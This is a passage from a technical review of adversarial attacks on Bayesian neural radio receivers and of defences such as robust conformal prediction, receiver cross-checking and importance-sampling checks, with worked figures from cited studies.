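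The detection scores vary more. Uncertainty appears to detect the one-step attack well, which may explain some of the early optimism. Under PGD+, three of the methods score far below 50, the level of chance, so rejecting uncertain predictions mostly removes clean images. HMC scores 60. On pictures of clothing it scores only 41, though the other methods score 24 to 29. More accurate inference seems to preserve some useful disagreement, but not enough to make detection reliable.

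The HMC result comes from a network with 100,000 weights, and Feng and colleagues leave open whether it holds in larger networks. They dispute the relevance of the theory for infinitely wide networks to the experiments, but do not dispute the theory itself.

A later study re-examined a 2018 claim by Smith and Gal that dropout sampling can detect attacks on photographs of cats and dogs. The noisy images used for comparison had pixel values up to 255, which the code cut off at 1. This made the noisy images nearly identical, and the network gave them very low uncertainty. With the errors corrected, detection was no better than chance.

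### Attacks aimed at the uncertainty itself

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) extended the attack in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* by letting the attacker choose a target distribution and search for the input whose averaged prediction comes closest to it. In one test, a small Bayesian network predicted the quality of a wine from chemical measurements, using weights drawn by a form of HMC. The attack raised the predicted probability that the quality exceeded 7.5 from almost zero to more than 90%.

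The attacker didn't need the exact network, since perturbations designed on a different architecture worked almost as well. The attack was weaker but still effective when the attacker had only a third of the training data. This matters for radio because an attacker might not have the receiver's weights but could probably simulate similar training data.

Arce and colleagues attacked a network trained to recognise images of digits. Raising its uncertainty about digits was easier than lowering its uncertainty about letters, which were absent from its training data, but the attacks still nearly eliminated the difference in uncertainty between the two. Obadinma and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between raising and lowering uncertainty in ordinary classifiers. Bortolussi and colleagues had already acknowledged that suitable attacks easily fool detectors based on uncertainty.

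One response is to include the attacker in Bayesian training. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains networks on inputs altered by a modelled attacker, either alone or mixed equally with clean data, and its tests include PGD+. Feng and colleagues caution that when the training data are replaced this way, the method no longer approximates the original model's weight posterior. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* explicitly distinguishes its "robust posterior" from the ordinary one. In either case, the protection would come from the attacks in the training objective, not from uncertainty about the weights alone.

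### Bayesian classifiers of radio signals

The most relevant radio experiment with a deliberate attack tests modulation classification, not bit recovery. In *A Bayesian Neural Network for Robust Automatic Modulation Classification*, Ben Nasr, Freitas de Araujo-Filho and colleagues (2025) penalize the variance of the weights and use a prior with adjustable skewness and tails. When the perturbation was weak relative to the noise, their classifier resisted one-step attacks, PGD and an automatically tuned version of PGD better than conventional classifiers did.

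This result is encouraging, but it is not clear evidence that disagreement among the sampled networks protects against attack. A penalty on weight variance makes those networks more alike, so the benefit may come from smoother responses to the input. The evidence would also be stronger if the attacks targeted the loss of the averaged prediction, given how much that choice affected the earlier image tests. A better classification rate under attack does not show whether the remaining errors have low confidence.

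### Outliers in the training data

*Robust Bayesian Learning for Reliable Wireless AI* (Zecchin, Park and colleagues, 2022) addresses accidental corruption. One of its two changes to Bayesian training is to score the average of m sampled networks. Ordinary training scores each network separately, which favours networks that each do reasonably well alone. Scoring the average lets different networks cover different possibilities. This helped in locating a transmitter from signal strengths, where several distant positions can fit the same measurements and each network can describe only one.

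The other change limits the influence of outliers. It replaces the usual loss, −ln p, with

(1 − p^(1−t)) / (1 − t),

where p is the probability given to the correct answer and t is below 1. The usual loss has no upper limit, while this one never exceeds 1/(1 − t). With t = 0.7, a wrong answer with an LLR of size 7.2 has a loss of 2.9 instead of 7.2, so a few corrupted examples have less influence on the network.

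Zecchin and colleagues tested the combination on modulation classification, adding an interfering signal to half of the training examples and none of the test signals. With suitable settings, accuracy rose by 5% and the expected calibration error was a fifth of that under ordinary Bayesian training. This setup is the reverse of an attack on a finished receiver, where the training data is clean and the received signals are corrupted.

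The conventionally trained classifier in this experiment was also underconfident, and the new loss tends to raise confidence. If the true probability of a bit is z, the output that minimizes the average loss has log-odds of

(1/t) · ln[z/(1 − z)].

The loss with t = 0.7 makes all the log-odds 43% too large, so a true probability of 90% is reported as 96%. This can offset the underconfidence that interference causes in training. In a receiver trained on clean signals, the same loss would make the LLRs overconfident even without an attack.

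## Prediction sets with coverage guarantees under attack

With conformal prediction, a receiver returns a set of candidates instead of a single decision, and the set is guaranteed to contain the correct one at a chosen rate. This guarantee is available for any network. Averaging over plausible networks changes the receiver's probabilities but doesn't guarantee how often they are right.

### Building the set

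Suppose an engineer wants a QPSK demodulator whose prediction sets omit the transmitted symbol at most 10% of the time. The engineer has 99 received signals that were not used in training and whose true symbols are known.

1. For each of the 99 signals y, compute the score −ln Q(x | y), where x is the symbol actually sent. A high score means that the network gave the truth a low probability.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold q. The rank is (99 + 1) × 0.9, rounded up when it isn't a whole number.
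3. For a new signal, compute the score of all four symbols and keep those that score at most q.

If q is 1.6, the set contains every symbol with a probability of at least 20%. Probabilities of 70%, 25%, 4% and 1% give a set of two symbols.

The method assumes that the 99 calibration signals and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. The true symbol's score for the new signal is then equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it is among the lowest 90 with 90% probability. This holds however accurate the network is, though a poor network has a higher threshold and larger sets.

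With a target error rate α, the guarantee is

P(true symbol is in the set) ≥ 1 − α,

where the probability is over the calibration signals and the new signal together. For one particular draw of 99 calibration signals, the coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The guarantee also doesn't apply to each kind of signal separately. A demodulator could cover 95% of ordinary signals and only 45% of signals in deep fades, and still reach 90% overall if one signal in ten is in a deep fade.

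An attacker breaks the premise by changing the new signal after calibration. The signal's score no longer comes from the same process as the other 99, and its rank can be whatever the attacker can make it.

### Tests on radio signals

*Calibrating AI Models for Wireless Communications via Conformal Prediction* (Cohen, Park and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to a demodulator for an eight-point constellation at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB. The simulation had no attacker, but the channel rotated each frame by a random phase and imperfect transmitter hardware distorted the constellation. A small network learned from a few dozen pilots per frame, and the results are averages over 50 frames.

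The naive baseline takes the smallest set of symbols to which the network assigns at least 90% probability. With few pilots, these sets contained the true symbol less than 90% of the time because the network was overconfident. All the conformal versions reached 90% coverage, with larger sets that shrank as the number of pilots grew.

Prediction sets are largest when pilots are scarce, because some pilots must be set aside for calibration. If 16 pilots are split evenly between training and calibration, the threshold should be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist. The threshold is therefore infinite, and every set contains all eight symbols. Cross-validation avoids the split by training several networks, each without some of the pilots, and it gave smaller sets. For a 10% error target, its guaranteed coverage is only about 80%, although the measured coverage was above 90%.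 Averaging over sampled weights, as in Bayesian learning, also made the sets smaller, so Bayesian learning can be usefully combined with conformal prediction.

Cohen and colleagues also predicted received signal strength from real measurements, using an online version that widens the interval after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success. This version reached 90% coverage with intervals about 8% wider than the naive ones. Its long-run coverage holds for any sequence of data, even one that an attacker chooses. However, it needs the true value after every prediction, which isn't available for data symbols in a block that failed to decode. Because the guarantee covers only the long run, the misses could also all fall within the attack.

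### Correcting approximate posteriors

*Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference* (Patel, McNamara and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) applies the same correction to amortized posteriors. Its method, CANVI, scores each simulated pair of parameters θ and observation x by 1/q(θ | x), where q is the network's posterior density. The simulator can supply as many calibration pairs as needed. CANVI can also choose among several networks by the size of their corrected regions, but it must then recalibrate on fresh simulations because the choice has already used the first batch.

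On a time-series model with two parameters, the 95% regions of a network trained on the ELBO contained the true parameters only 4% of the time. A network trained to minimize D(P‖Q) reached 93%. CANVI brought both to 95%, but it can't restore information that the approximation has lost, so the ELBO network's corrected regions were larger, with an average area of 1.32 compared with 0.75 for the other network. On simulated galaxy spectra with 11 parameters, CANVI raised the ELBO network's coverage from 68% to 95% by making the regions so large that their estimated volume was infinite.

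The guarantee covers new data from the same simulator. Patel and colleagues leave misspecified simulators to future work, and an attacked observation is a case of misspecification. O'Callaghan and colleagues later proposed an error model that addresses misspecification, but not through a conformal correction.

### Raising the threshold

Robust conformal prediction accounts for attacks of limited size. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) traces the approach to Gendler and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that ordinary conformal sets lose their coverage under small perturbations.

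Suppose no allowed perturbation can raise the true symbol's score by more than B. If the clean score is at most q, the attacked score is at most q + B. A set with threshold q + B therefore contains the true symbol whenever the ordinary set for the clean signal would contain it, which happens at least 90% of the time. Only the clean signal, which the receiver never observes, has to be exchangeable with the calibration data.

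The repeated-bit example from the section on misspecification shows the effect. The transmitter sends +0.2 or −0.2 a thousand times through noise of variance 1. Each bit value's score is the negative of the LLR in its favour. On clean signals the true bit's score averages −80 with a standard deviation of 12.6, so q is about −64. An attacker with enough energy to shift every sample by 0.3 can move the LLR by at most 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 120, so the robust threshold is q + 120, or about +56. The table shows the prediction sets when the transmitted bit is +.

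| Offset added | Ordinary set | Robust set, allowing for 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Right bit 90%, empty 10% | Right bit 97%, both 3% |
| −0.3 | Empty 97%, wrong bit 3% | Both 90%, wrong bit 10% |
| −0.4 | Wrong bit 90%, empty 10% | Wrong bit 97%, both 3% |

Under the −0.3 attack, exact Bayesian inference without an offset in the model was almost certain of the wrong bit. The robust set usually contains both values, which is the right answer, and it has little downside on clean signals. The ordinary set is sometimes empty because this receiver is right far more often than the 90% target requires. The robust set's guarantee fails abruptly once the attack exceeds the budget. At −0.4, the attacked signal looks exactly like a clean −, and the robust set's coverage falls from 90% to 3%.

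### Finding the bound

A one-line formula gives B for the repeated bit, but finding B for a deep network takes more work. A loose bound makes the prediction sets larger than necessary.

Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, limit the network's Lipschitz constant by design. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. If the network has constant Lₙ and the score has constant Lₛ with respect to the network's output, a perturbation of norm ε changes the score by at most Lₙ · Lₛ · ε. Their networks have Lₙ = 1, so computing the bound B takes almost no time.

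On ImageNet, with ε = 0.02 and a 10% error target, the method's prediction sets averaged 111 of the 1,000 labels and covered 97.4% of test images. CAS, an earlier method that relies on random noise, returned all 1,000 labels for every image. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CAS, which used a different network. It also used only 500 images because each one took about 8 seconds.

Formal verification instead uses a solver to bound how much the score can change near each input. Massena and colleagues describe two versions of one such method, VRCP. One runs the solver on every new input. The other runs it only during calibration, replacing each calibration score with its worst case under attack. The second version is valid because an attacked signal can't score worse than its worst case, and the worst-case scores of the calibration and test signals are exchangeable. This version would suit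 a receiver, which has about a millisecond per slot, because it adds no computation after calibration. But the solvers' bounds become loose and slow to compute as networks grow, and Massena and colleagues could not run VRCP on ImageNet.

Randomized smoothing, the basis of the certified calibration bounds described earlier, works with any network. Here it averages the score over noisy copies of the input, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that this averaging itself gives a Lipschitz bound. For an output between 0 and 1 and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the average becomes 1/σ-Lipschitz after passing through Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution Φ. Estimating the average is difficult, and earlier methods needed around 10,000 copies per input to produce reasonably small prediction sets. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi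 and Bojchevski, 2025) reduced this to about 150 by recording only whether each copy's score passes a threshold.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, use a single noisy copy. They add noise once to every calibration input and once to the new input, which keeps them exchangeable. If the set for a noisy copy of some clean input contains the truth with probability β, then after a perturbation of norm r the probability is still at least

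Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ).

This expression is convex in β, so its average over inputs is at least its value at the average β. Calibrating for a clean coverage of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + r/σ) is therefore enough to guarantee 90% coverage under attack. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, with σ = 0.5.

| Perturbation r | Calibration level | Measured clean coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
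| 0.06 | 92.0% | 92.1% | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | 96.3% | 96.6% | 3.7 |
| 0.50 | 98.9% | 99.0% | 5.3 |
| 0.75 | 99.7% | 100% | 10 |

The sets jumped to all ten labels because there were too few calibration scores. A level of 99.7% needs about 370, and the experiment had about 205, so the threshold was infinite. On ImageNet the sets averaged 14 labels at r = 0.06. Massena and colleagues needed 111 labels for a smaller perturbation, but they used a different network. The coverage guarantee under attack holds only on average over the random noise, so an attacker who knows the noise sample in advance can break it.

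These radii are much smaller than the perturbations used to attack neural receivers. In the simulations by Saini and colleagues, a perturbation at −10 dB has a norm of about 19 over the whole grid, where a typical signal value has size 1. To get even r/σ = 1, smoothing would have to add noise with over 700 times the signal's power. Smoothing the whole grid therefore can't certify a receiver against that attack. A bound that uses the receiver's structure might do better, but only if the receiver is insensitive to such perturbations.

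*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) applies the same approach to certifying that an attack has not changed a decision. Its fast check certified 56% of ImageNet predictions, compared with 70% for full smoothing, and reduced the certification step from 1,950 network runs to one. However, up to 5% of inputs may pass the check even though an attack has changed the decision. The check also passes wrong decisions that stay the same under attack, so it cannot replace a prediction set that contains the true answer.

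### Larger attacks and poisoned pilots

An engineer who is unsure of the attack budget can assume a larger one. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) found that, on corrupted images, the prediction sets grew steeply with the size of the assumed shift, towards the set of all classes. Massena and colleagues instead keep the ordinary sets and compute bounds on their coverage. With high probability, these bounds hold at every attack strength at once, so an engineer could use them to see how coverage declines as the PSR rises, without choosing a budget in advance.

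Coverage can also be much lower on the inputs an attacker targets than it is on average. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested models on four-option questions under pressure from peers that all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage was 76% overall but only 47% on the group of questions an attacker would target. An attacker who saw only the prediction sets and targeted the largest ones lowered coverage on those questions by about 38 points. Robust sets keep their average coverage against attacks within the budget, but the 10% of blocks they are allowed to miss could still include the most important ones.

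An attacker may want to enlarge the prediction sets rather than break coverage. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that makes the sets as large as possible. Against a receiver, this would work like jamming, since the message could be lost even if every set contained the truth.

Poisoning the calibration data can have either effect. If the threshold is the 90th smallest of 99 scores, an attacker who makes any ten scores extremely large makes the threshold extremely large too, and every set then contains all the symbols. An attacker who instead makes the ten largest scores very small lowers the threshold to the original 80th smallest score, and coverage drops to 80%. Poisoning is a realistic concern for a receiver that calibrates on pilots, because the most transferable attack that Saini and colleagues found concentrated its energy on the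 pilots. Massena and colleagues list their own method and CAS as able to handle poisoning, and five other robust methods as unable to.

### What a decoder can do with a set

Cohen, Park and colleagues point out in *Calibrating AI Models for Few-Shot Demodulation via Conformal Prediction* that a demodulator can meet any coverage target by always returning every symbol. For QPSK, a set of all four symbols always contains the transmitted one but carries no information. *Conformal Calibration* (2025), which covers wireless systems more broadly, also distinguishes valid sets from informative ones.

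A smaller set can still be useful. If it contains the symbols for 00 and 01, the first bit is probably 0 and the second is unknown. If it contains 00 and 11, the two bits are probably equal, but an ordinary LDPC decoder can't use that relationship because it takes a separate LLR for each bit.

The simplest way to convert a prediction set to LLRs is to assign zero to each bit on which the symbols in the set disagree. In the earlier decoding example, two neighbours with LLRs of −7.2 changed a correct bit's LLR from +3 to about −0.7. If the receiver's sets left both neighbours undecided, their checks would contribute nothing and the bit would end the round at +5.3.

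Even when all the symbols in a prediction set have the same value for a bit, the decoder can't treat that bit as certain. With 90% coverage, about 139 of the 1,392 transmitted symbols in the Sionna example would be missing from their sets. An LLR magnitude of about 2.2, which corresponds to 90% confidence, would be reasonable on average for such a bit. But using the same magnitude for all of them discards the differences in confidence between symbols that a well-calibrated receiver would provide on clean signals.

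Covering every symbol in a block at once is much harder. If the designer divides a 10% error target equally among the 1,392 symbols, each symbol's target is 0.007%, and calibration needs almost 14,000 scores. The designer could instead treat each block as one example and score it by its worst symbol. This would need as few as nine calibration blocks, but a single bad symbol would raise the threshold for all the others.

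The error-correcting code limits how large the prediction sets can be. The code in the Sionna example doubles the number of bits, so no decoder can recover every message if more than half of the coded bits are undecided, even if the rest are correct. Two-symbol sets that settle one bit each would leave exactly half undecided, which is the limit.

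## Checking a confident answer against a second calculation

A prediction set and an LLR both come from the network's probabilities. If those probabilities are confidently wrong, the output may still look normal. A second calculation on the same signal may reveal the error by giving a different answer. That calculation could use another receiver, a simulation that starts from the inferred values, or a slower method that computes the posterior without a network.

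### Two receivers on the same signal

In the 16 scenarios mentioned earlier, Elnashar ran the public DeepRx model alongside a conventional receiver, each followed by the same min-sum LDPC decoder.

The baseline scenario has 16-QAM, a slow-moving phone and two pilot symbols per slot. Each of the other 15 scenarios changes only the channel model, the Doppler shift (a frequency change caused by movement), the modulation, the number of pilot symbols or the spread of echo delays. Each scenario covers 11 signal-to-noise ratios from −2 to 18 dB, with 200 slots at each. The table shows the signal-to-noise ratio at which the BLER reaches 10%, with a standard error of about 0.3 dB. The last two columns describe a combined receiver that switches between the two receivers.

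| Scenario | Conventional | DeepRx | Combined | Slots switched to conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 5.7% |
| Delay spread 30 ns | 14.2 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 19.6% |
| Delay spread 100 ns | 12.3 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 18.7% |
| Doppler 200 Hz | 12.5 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 13.5% |
| QPSK | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.0% |
| Three pilot symbols | 6.4 | Never | 6.4 | 94.7% |
| Doppler 500 Hz | Never | 12.4 | Never | 60.5% |

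In the other nine scenarios, the two receivers tied.

DeepRx was trained on data with only one or two pilot symbols. With three, it lost every block from 4 dB upward while its LLRs kept their normal sizes, which is the silent failure described earlier. An extra pilot symbol should make the receiver's job easier, and the conventional receiver had no failures at 8 dB in this scenario.

The 80% threshold for a confidently wrong bit corresponds to an LLR of ln 4, or about 1.39. With a familiar pilot layout, the share of such bits fell as the signal got stronger, instead of levelling off at about 7%. A 7% share is roughly enough by itself to make decoding fail, because at this code rate, about 0.64, even an ideal decoder that has only the bit decisions can correct at most about 6.8% of randomly placed errors.

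### Why a small correction cannot repair the bits

An engineer might prefer to keep DeepRx and train a second network to correct its LLRs, with a limit Δ on each correction so that the second network can't do much harm. Elnashar proves that this fails for confidently wrong bits. Suppose the correct sign is positive but the LLR L is below −Δ. Any allowed correction r is at most Δ, so

L + r < −Δ + Δ = 0,

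and the decision stays wrong. The same argument works with the signs reversed. The bit error rate after correction is therefore at least the share of bits that were wrong by more than Δ. With Δ = ln 4, that is 7% in the three-pilot scenario, however good the second network is. An LLR of −7.2 could rise only to about −5.8.

The proof covers bit decisions before the decoder, so block errors could still fall. A correction could move an LLR from −1.5 to −0.1, and the decoder would then easily fix that bit. A higher limit would allow the second network to repair more wrong bits, but also to flip more correct ones.

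### Choosing which receiver to believe

Elnashar's combined receiver instead forwards one receiver's LLRs unchanged. It chooses between them once per slot, before decoding, using one of two detectors.

The disagreement detector counts the bits on which the receivers disagree. If they disagree on more than 5% of the slot's 16,224 coded bits, the detector switches to the conventional receiver. The table above shows results with this detector.

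The confidence detector uses only the bits on which the two receivers disagree. It divides each receiver's LLR magnitudes by that receiver's median, because the two receivers' LLRs have different scales. If DeepRx has the larger scaled magnitude on more than half of those bits, the detector keeps DeepRx.

With three pilot symbols, the disagreement detector switched in 94.7% of slots on average, and the combined receiver reached 10% BLER at 6.4 dB, the same as the conventional receiver. The recovery may still be incomplete between 8 and 18 dB, where every DeepRx block failed and the switching rate ranged from 84% to 100%. Where the rate was 84%, the 16% of blocks left to DeepRx must have failed. The 6.4 dB figure marks only where the BLER crosses 10%, so it would not show a later rise.

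At a Doppler shift of 500 Hz, the conventional receiver failed instead, losing about 95% of its blocks because the channel changed too fast for it. DeepRx still worked, but the disagreement detector kept switching to the conventional receiver. Even at 18 dB it did so in 18% of slots, which alone puts the BLER at about 17%. In the other slots at 18 dB, the two receivers must have agreed on at least 95% of bits. This contradicts Elnashar's description of the conventional receiver's bits as effectively random, because random bits would differ from DeepRx's on about half the positions and trigger a switch in every slot.

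On the fast channel, the confidence detector came within 0.06 dB of DeepRx. But with three pilot symbols, it let through some of the failures because DeepRx's wrong LLRs were large enough to decide the vote.

Changing the disagreement threshold didn't resolve the conflict. Thresholds of 1% and 5% worked for the three-pilot scenario and failed at 500 Hz, while 20% and 50% did the opposite. At 10%, the combined receiver recovered only partly in both scenarios. Requiring both detectors to accept DeepRx gave the same results as the disagreement detector alone, and requiring only one gave the same results as the confidence detector alone. The disagreement detector showed a milder weakness in the QPSK scenario, where it accepted a loss of about 2 dB because the two receivers agreed on most bits.

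### An attacker who targets both receivers

These failures came from accidental shifts, and Elnashar tested no attacks. The disagreement detector tolerates differences on up to 811 bits per slot, so an attacker who knows about the second receiver can cause that many errors in DeepRx alone without triggering a switch. To do more damage, the attacker can make both receivers wrong on the same bits. The pilots are an obvious target because both receivers depend on them. The confidence detector is easier to fool, since an attack that produces large wrong LLRs also makes the detector choose them.

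A search method in *ATLAS* (2025) could help measure this risk. It uses gradients through a neural and a conventional receiver to adjust the simulated conditions, maximizing the neural receiver's error while minimizing the conventional receiver's. It therefore finds the failures that comparing the two receivers is most likely to catch. If an engineer changed the objective to maximize both errors, the same search would look for conditions in which both receivers fail.

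The fallback may also become less useful as networks adapt to neural receivers. *Toward AI-Native 6G Air Interface* (2026) describes a mode with conventional pilots as essential for fallback, but also discusses sparser and irregular pilots that a neural receiver might handle better than conventional interpolation. With such pilots, a disagreement between the two receivers would more often mean that the conventional one was wrong.

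### Simulating data from the inferred values

Scientists often have no second inference method to run, but they can use a simulator to check the network's answer. A posterior predictive check draws parameters from the network's posterior, simulates data from each draw and compares the results with the observation. When Gloeckler and colleagues attacked a network that analysed neuron recordings, simulations from its posterior matched neither the clean recording nor the attacked one, which exposed the error.

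*Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* applies this check to 1,000 simulated neurons whose parameters came from outside the training range. Voltages simulated from the standard network's posterior were clearly biased. Training with an additional loss reduced the bias for almost all neurons.

This check requires one simulation per draw. A neuron model runs quickly, but the slowest gravitational-wave model in the next example takes roughly 20 seconds per simulation on one processor core, so 100 draws would take over half an hour.

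Wrong parameters can pass the check if they reproduce the data, as in the damped-pendulum task of O'Callaghan and colleagues. An attacker who makes a transmitted −1 look exactly like a clean +1 creates the same problem, because a simulated +1 then matches the received signal perfectly.

### Importance sampling against a known likelihood

If the likelihood has a formula, it can correct the network's answer as well as test it. Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, did this for signals from merging black holes. Their network, DINGO, estimates 15 parameters, including the masses and spins of the black holes and their position in the sky. Each sample θ from its posterior q gets the weight

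w = p(d | θ) · p(θ) / q(θ | d),

where d is the detector data. If q were exact, every weight would equal the evidence p(d). Unequal weights show where q is wrong, and the weighted samples follow the true posterior more closely. The sample efficiency for n samples is

ε = (Σw)² / (n · Σw²),

which is 100% when all the weights are equal and close to zero when a few samples carry most of the weight.

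The check can miss an error if the network is too confident. Suppose the correct probability of each bit value is 50%, but the network assigns 99% to one of them. With many samples, the efficiency is about 4%, which reveals the problem. With only 50 samples, there is a 60% chance that the other value never appears. If it doesn't, all the weights are equal, so the efficiency is 100%.

Dax and colleagues argue that NPE is fairly safe in this respect because its training minimizes the mass-covering divergence D(P‖Q). They still found that DINGO occasionally undersampled parts of the parameter space on real data. They recommend checking whether the estimate of p(d) stabilizes as the number of samples grows.

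For 42 observed mergers, with 100,000 samples each, the median efficiency was 10.9% under one wave model and 4.4% under a slower one. Standard samplers are often about a hundred times less efficient. For one event, weighting reduced the largest difference from a reference sampler in any single parameter's posterior from 0.053 to 0.002 nats. DINGO usually gives its first answer in under a minute. On one graphics card and 64 processor cores, weighting takes up to an hour with the faster wave model and about 10 hours with the slower one. Standard methods would need months per event with the slower model.

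Low efficiency was also a sign of bad data. A burst of detector noise with no signal had an efficiency of about 0.001%. Some real events were also below 1%, and several of those had known data problems.

The study includes a deliberate attack. Small perturbations barely moved DINGO's output, which Dax and colleagues attribute to its noisy training data and to a first layer built from the main components of clean signals. They then dropped the size limit. Starting from random noise, they took 400 gradient steps to find data for which the network gave almost the same posterior as for GW150914, the first gravitational wave ever detected. The efficiency was 0.006%, compared with 1.48% for the real data on the same network. (This was a simpler version of DINGO, since the full version reached 28.8% but was too difficult to attack with gradients.)

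The check caught this attack, but the attack was designed only to fool the network, and the altered data looked different from the real signal. A better-informed attacker would search for data that also make the wrong parameters likely under the formula. Importance sampling would not protect against this, because it corrects the network toward the posterior under the assumed noise model. In the earlier example of a bit sent 1,000 times, the receiver applied Bayes' rule exactly and was almost certain of the wrong bit. Its weights would all be equal, giving an efficiency of 100%, so the check would not reveal the error.

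### Using the comparison during training

Self-consistency training uses the same weights before deployment. Since w should not depend on θ, the spread of its logarithm measures the network's error, and computing it requires only the observation, not the true parameters. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* adds this term to the usual NPE loss:

variance over θ of [ln p(x | θ) + ln p(θ) − ln q(θ | x)].

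If the likelihood is known and the values of θ cover the whole posterior, the variance is zero only when q is exact. Unlike the Fisher penalty, the term therefore doesn't pull the network away from the correct posterior. x can come from unlabelled real observations, so training can include data that the simulator rarely produces.

In a ten-parameter Gaussian example, the researchers trained on 1,024 labelled simulations centred on 0 and 32 unlabelled observations centred on 3. Standard NPE failed on new data centred on 2 or beyond, while the network with the extra loss stayed accurate even past 3. As few as four unlabelled observations clearly improved the results.

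They also modelled air traffic from 15 European countries to the United States, using Stan, a standard statistics program, as the reference. The table gives the average distance between each network's posterior and Stan's, measured by how far probability would have to move to turn one into the other.

| Parameter | Standard NPE | 4 countries in extra loss | 8 countries | 15 countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
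| Effect of the previous year | 0.161 | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.009 |
| Effect of household debt | 0.154 | 0.112 | 0.068 | 0.014 |
| Noise level (logarithm) | 0.304 | 0.282 | 0.170 | 0.011 |

The last column has the most impressive results, but for those the researchers tested the network on the same 15 observations it had trained on. The results for four and eight countries are a better guide to how it performs on new data, and the improvement for the noise level was modest.

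The method adds computation only during training. The air-traffic networks trained on a laptop, and the longest experiment, on images, took about 100 minutes on one graphics card. The method works less well when a second network has to estimate the likelihood, because the two networks can be consistent with each other and both be wrong, for example if the posterior equals the prior and the likelihood is flat.

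The choice of θ also matters for false confidence. The experiments drew θ from the network's current posterior. For a single bit, the variance is then

q(1 − q) · (correct LLR − network's LLR)²,

where q is the probability the network gives to one value. If the correct LLR is 0, a network LLR of 2 has a loss of 0.42, while an LLR of 7.2 has a loss of only 0.04. The loss hardly penalizes the more confident error because the neglected value almost never comes up. Drawing both bit values equally often would give losses of 1 and 13 instead, which seems a better choice for a receiver.

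### Comparison with a reference sampler

A direct way to judge a network's posterior is to compare it with the correct one, computed by a slower method. Doeser and Jasche (2026) did this for a simulated universe in *Learning the Universe*. The task was to infer the initial density at each of 32 × 32 × 32 points (32,768 unknowns) from a noisy map of the present density. They chose a simplified model of gravity whose gradients are available, so that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) could sample the posterior. They drew about three million samples with HMC and kept 59,880 that were roughly independent.

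They compared these with samples from two kinds of generative network. One was a normalizing flow, which gives the probability density of each sample, and the other was related to diffusion models. They trained each on up to 59,880 simulations in the main comparison.

Both networks passed the usual tests. Their average maps closely matched HMC's, and so did the posteriors for individual points. But the power spectrum of the variance, which describes how uncertainty is arranged across the map, was off by up to 30%. The flow's estimates of how probable one complete map was relative to another were also wrong, often by orders of magnitude. With so many unknowns, an error of 0.001 nats per point, if it always had the same sign, would add up to a factor of about 10¹⁴.

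The networks trained on ordinary simulations gave slightly too much variance at individual points, so their posteriors were not simply overconfident. Doeser and Jasche warn against concluding that neural methods err on the side of caution, since a more realistic model could behave differently. Their test involved no attack, and the simulator was correct by design.

The flow was still improving at 262,144 simulations, but it is estimated to need at least ten times as many to match HMC. Training it took four large graphics cards. The comparison with HMC requires a known likelihood and a simulator with gradients, which real applications often lack.

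A comparison on one observation can reveal errors that a coverage test hides by averaging over many. A receiver designer could make a similar comparison on a short code by summing the probabilities of all possible messages to get exact LLRs, then checking the network's LLRs against them on both clean and attacked signals. HMC would not work on the bits because it requires continuous unknowns.

### What a receiver can check while it runs

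The closest equivalent of a posterior predictive check is to re-encode the decoded message, map it to symbols x̂, multiply by the channel estimate ĥ and subtract the result from the received signal:

r = y − ĥ·x̂.

If the message and the channel estimate are right, the residual r contains only noise and any perturbation. In Saini and colleagues' set-up, the noise power is about 0.32 per cell. A perturbation at −10 dB adds 0.10, which raises the average power of r by 32%, whereas chance changes that average by only about 1.7% over 3,584 received values. A perturbation at −20 dB raises it by 3%, which is much harder to notice. These are best-case figures, because a real receiver has to estimate the noise power and the channel, and ordinary interference also raises the power of r.

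The check works on whole blocks but not on single symbols. When an attack pushes a symbol closer to the wrong constellation point, the wrong bits fit the received value better than the right ones. Only the pilots and the code's parity checks can reveal the mistake, so the receiver has to decode the block before the comparison is useful.

The checksum in each block is simpler and more reliable. A 24-bit checksum, which 5G uses for large blocks, lets through about one in 17 million randomly corrupted blocks. It doesn't depend on the noise model or the LLRs. However, the base station may have to decode both sets of LLRs to choose between two receivers this way.

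Importance sampling would be difficult to run on a received grid. The likelihood of a message depends on the unknown channel, so the receiver would have to average over possible channels for every candidate message. Self-consistency training has the same difficulty, but it adds no delay once training is done.

Another option is to run the second calculation only when the channel seems to have changed. *VERITAS* (Soltani, Löhning and Chowdhury, 2025) describes a monitor for DeepRx that compresses the pilots from 30 milliseconds of signal into 256 numbers. If these lie too far from the clusters formed by the training data, the monitor starts a conventional receiver for comparison. In simulations, it detected 99% of changes in the type of channel, 97% of changes in the transmitter's speed, and 38% to 78% of changes in delay spread, depending on the size of the change and the monitor's settings.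 The settings with the best detection also raised more false alarms, in up to 20% of familiar cases.

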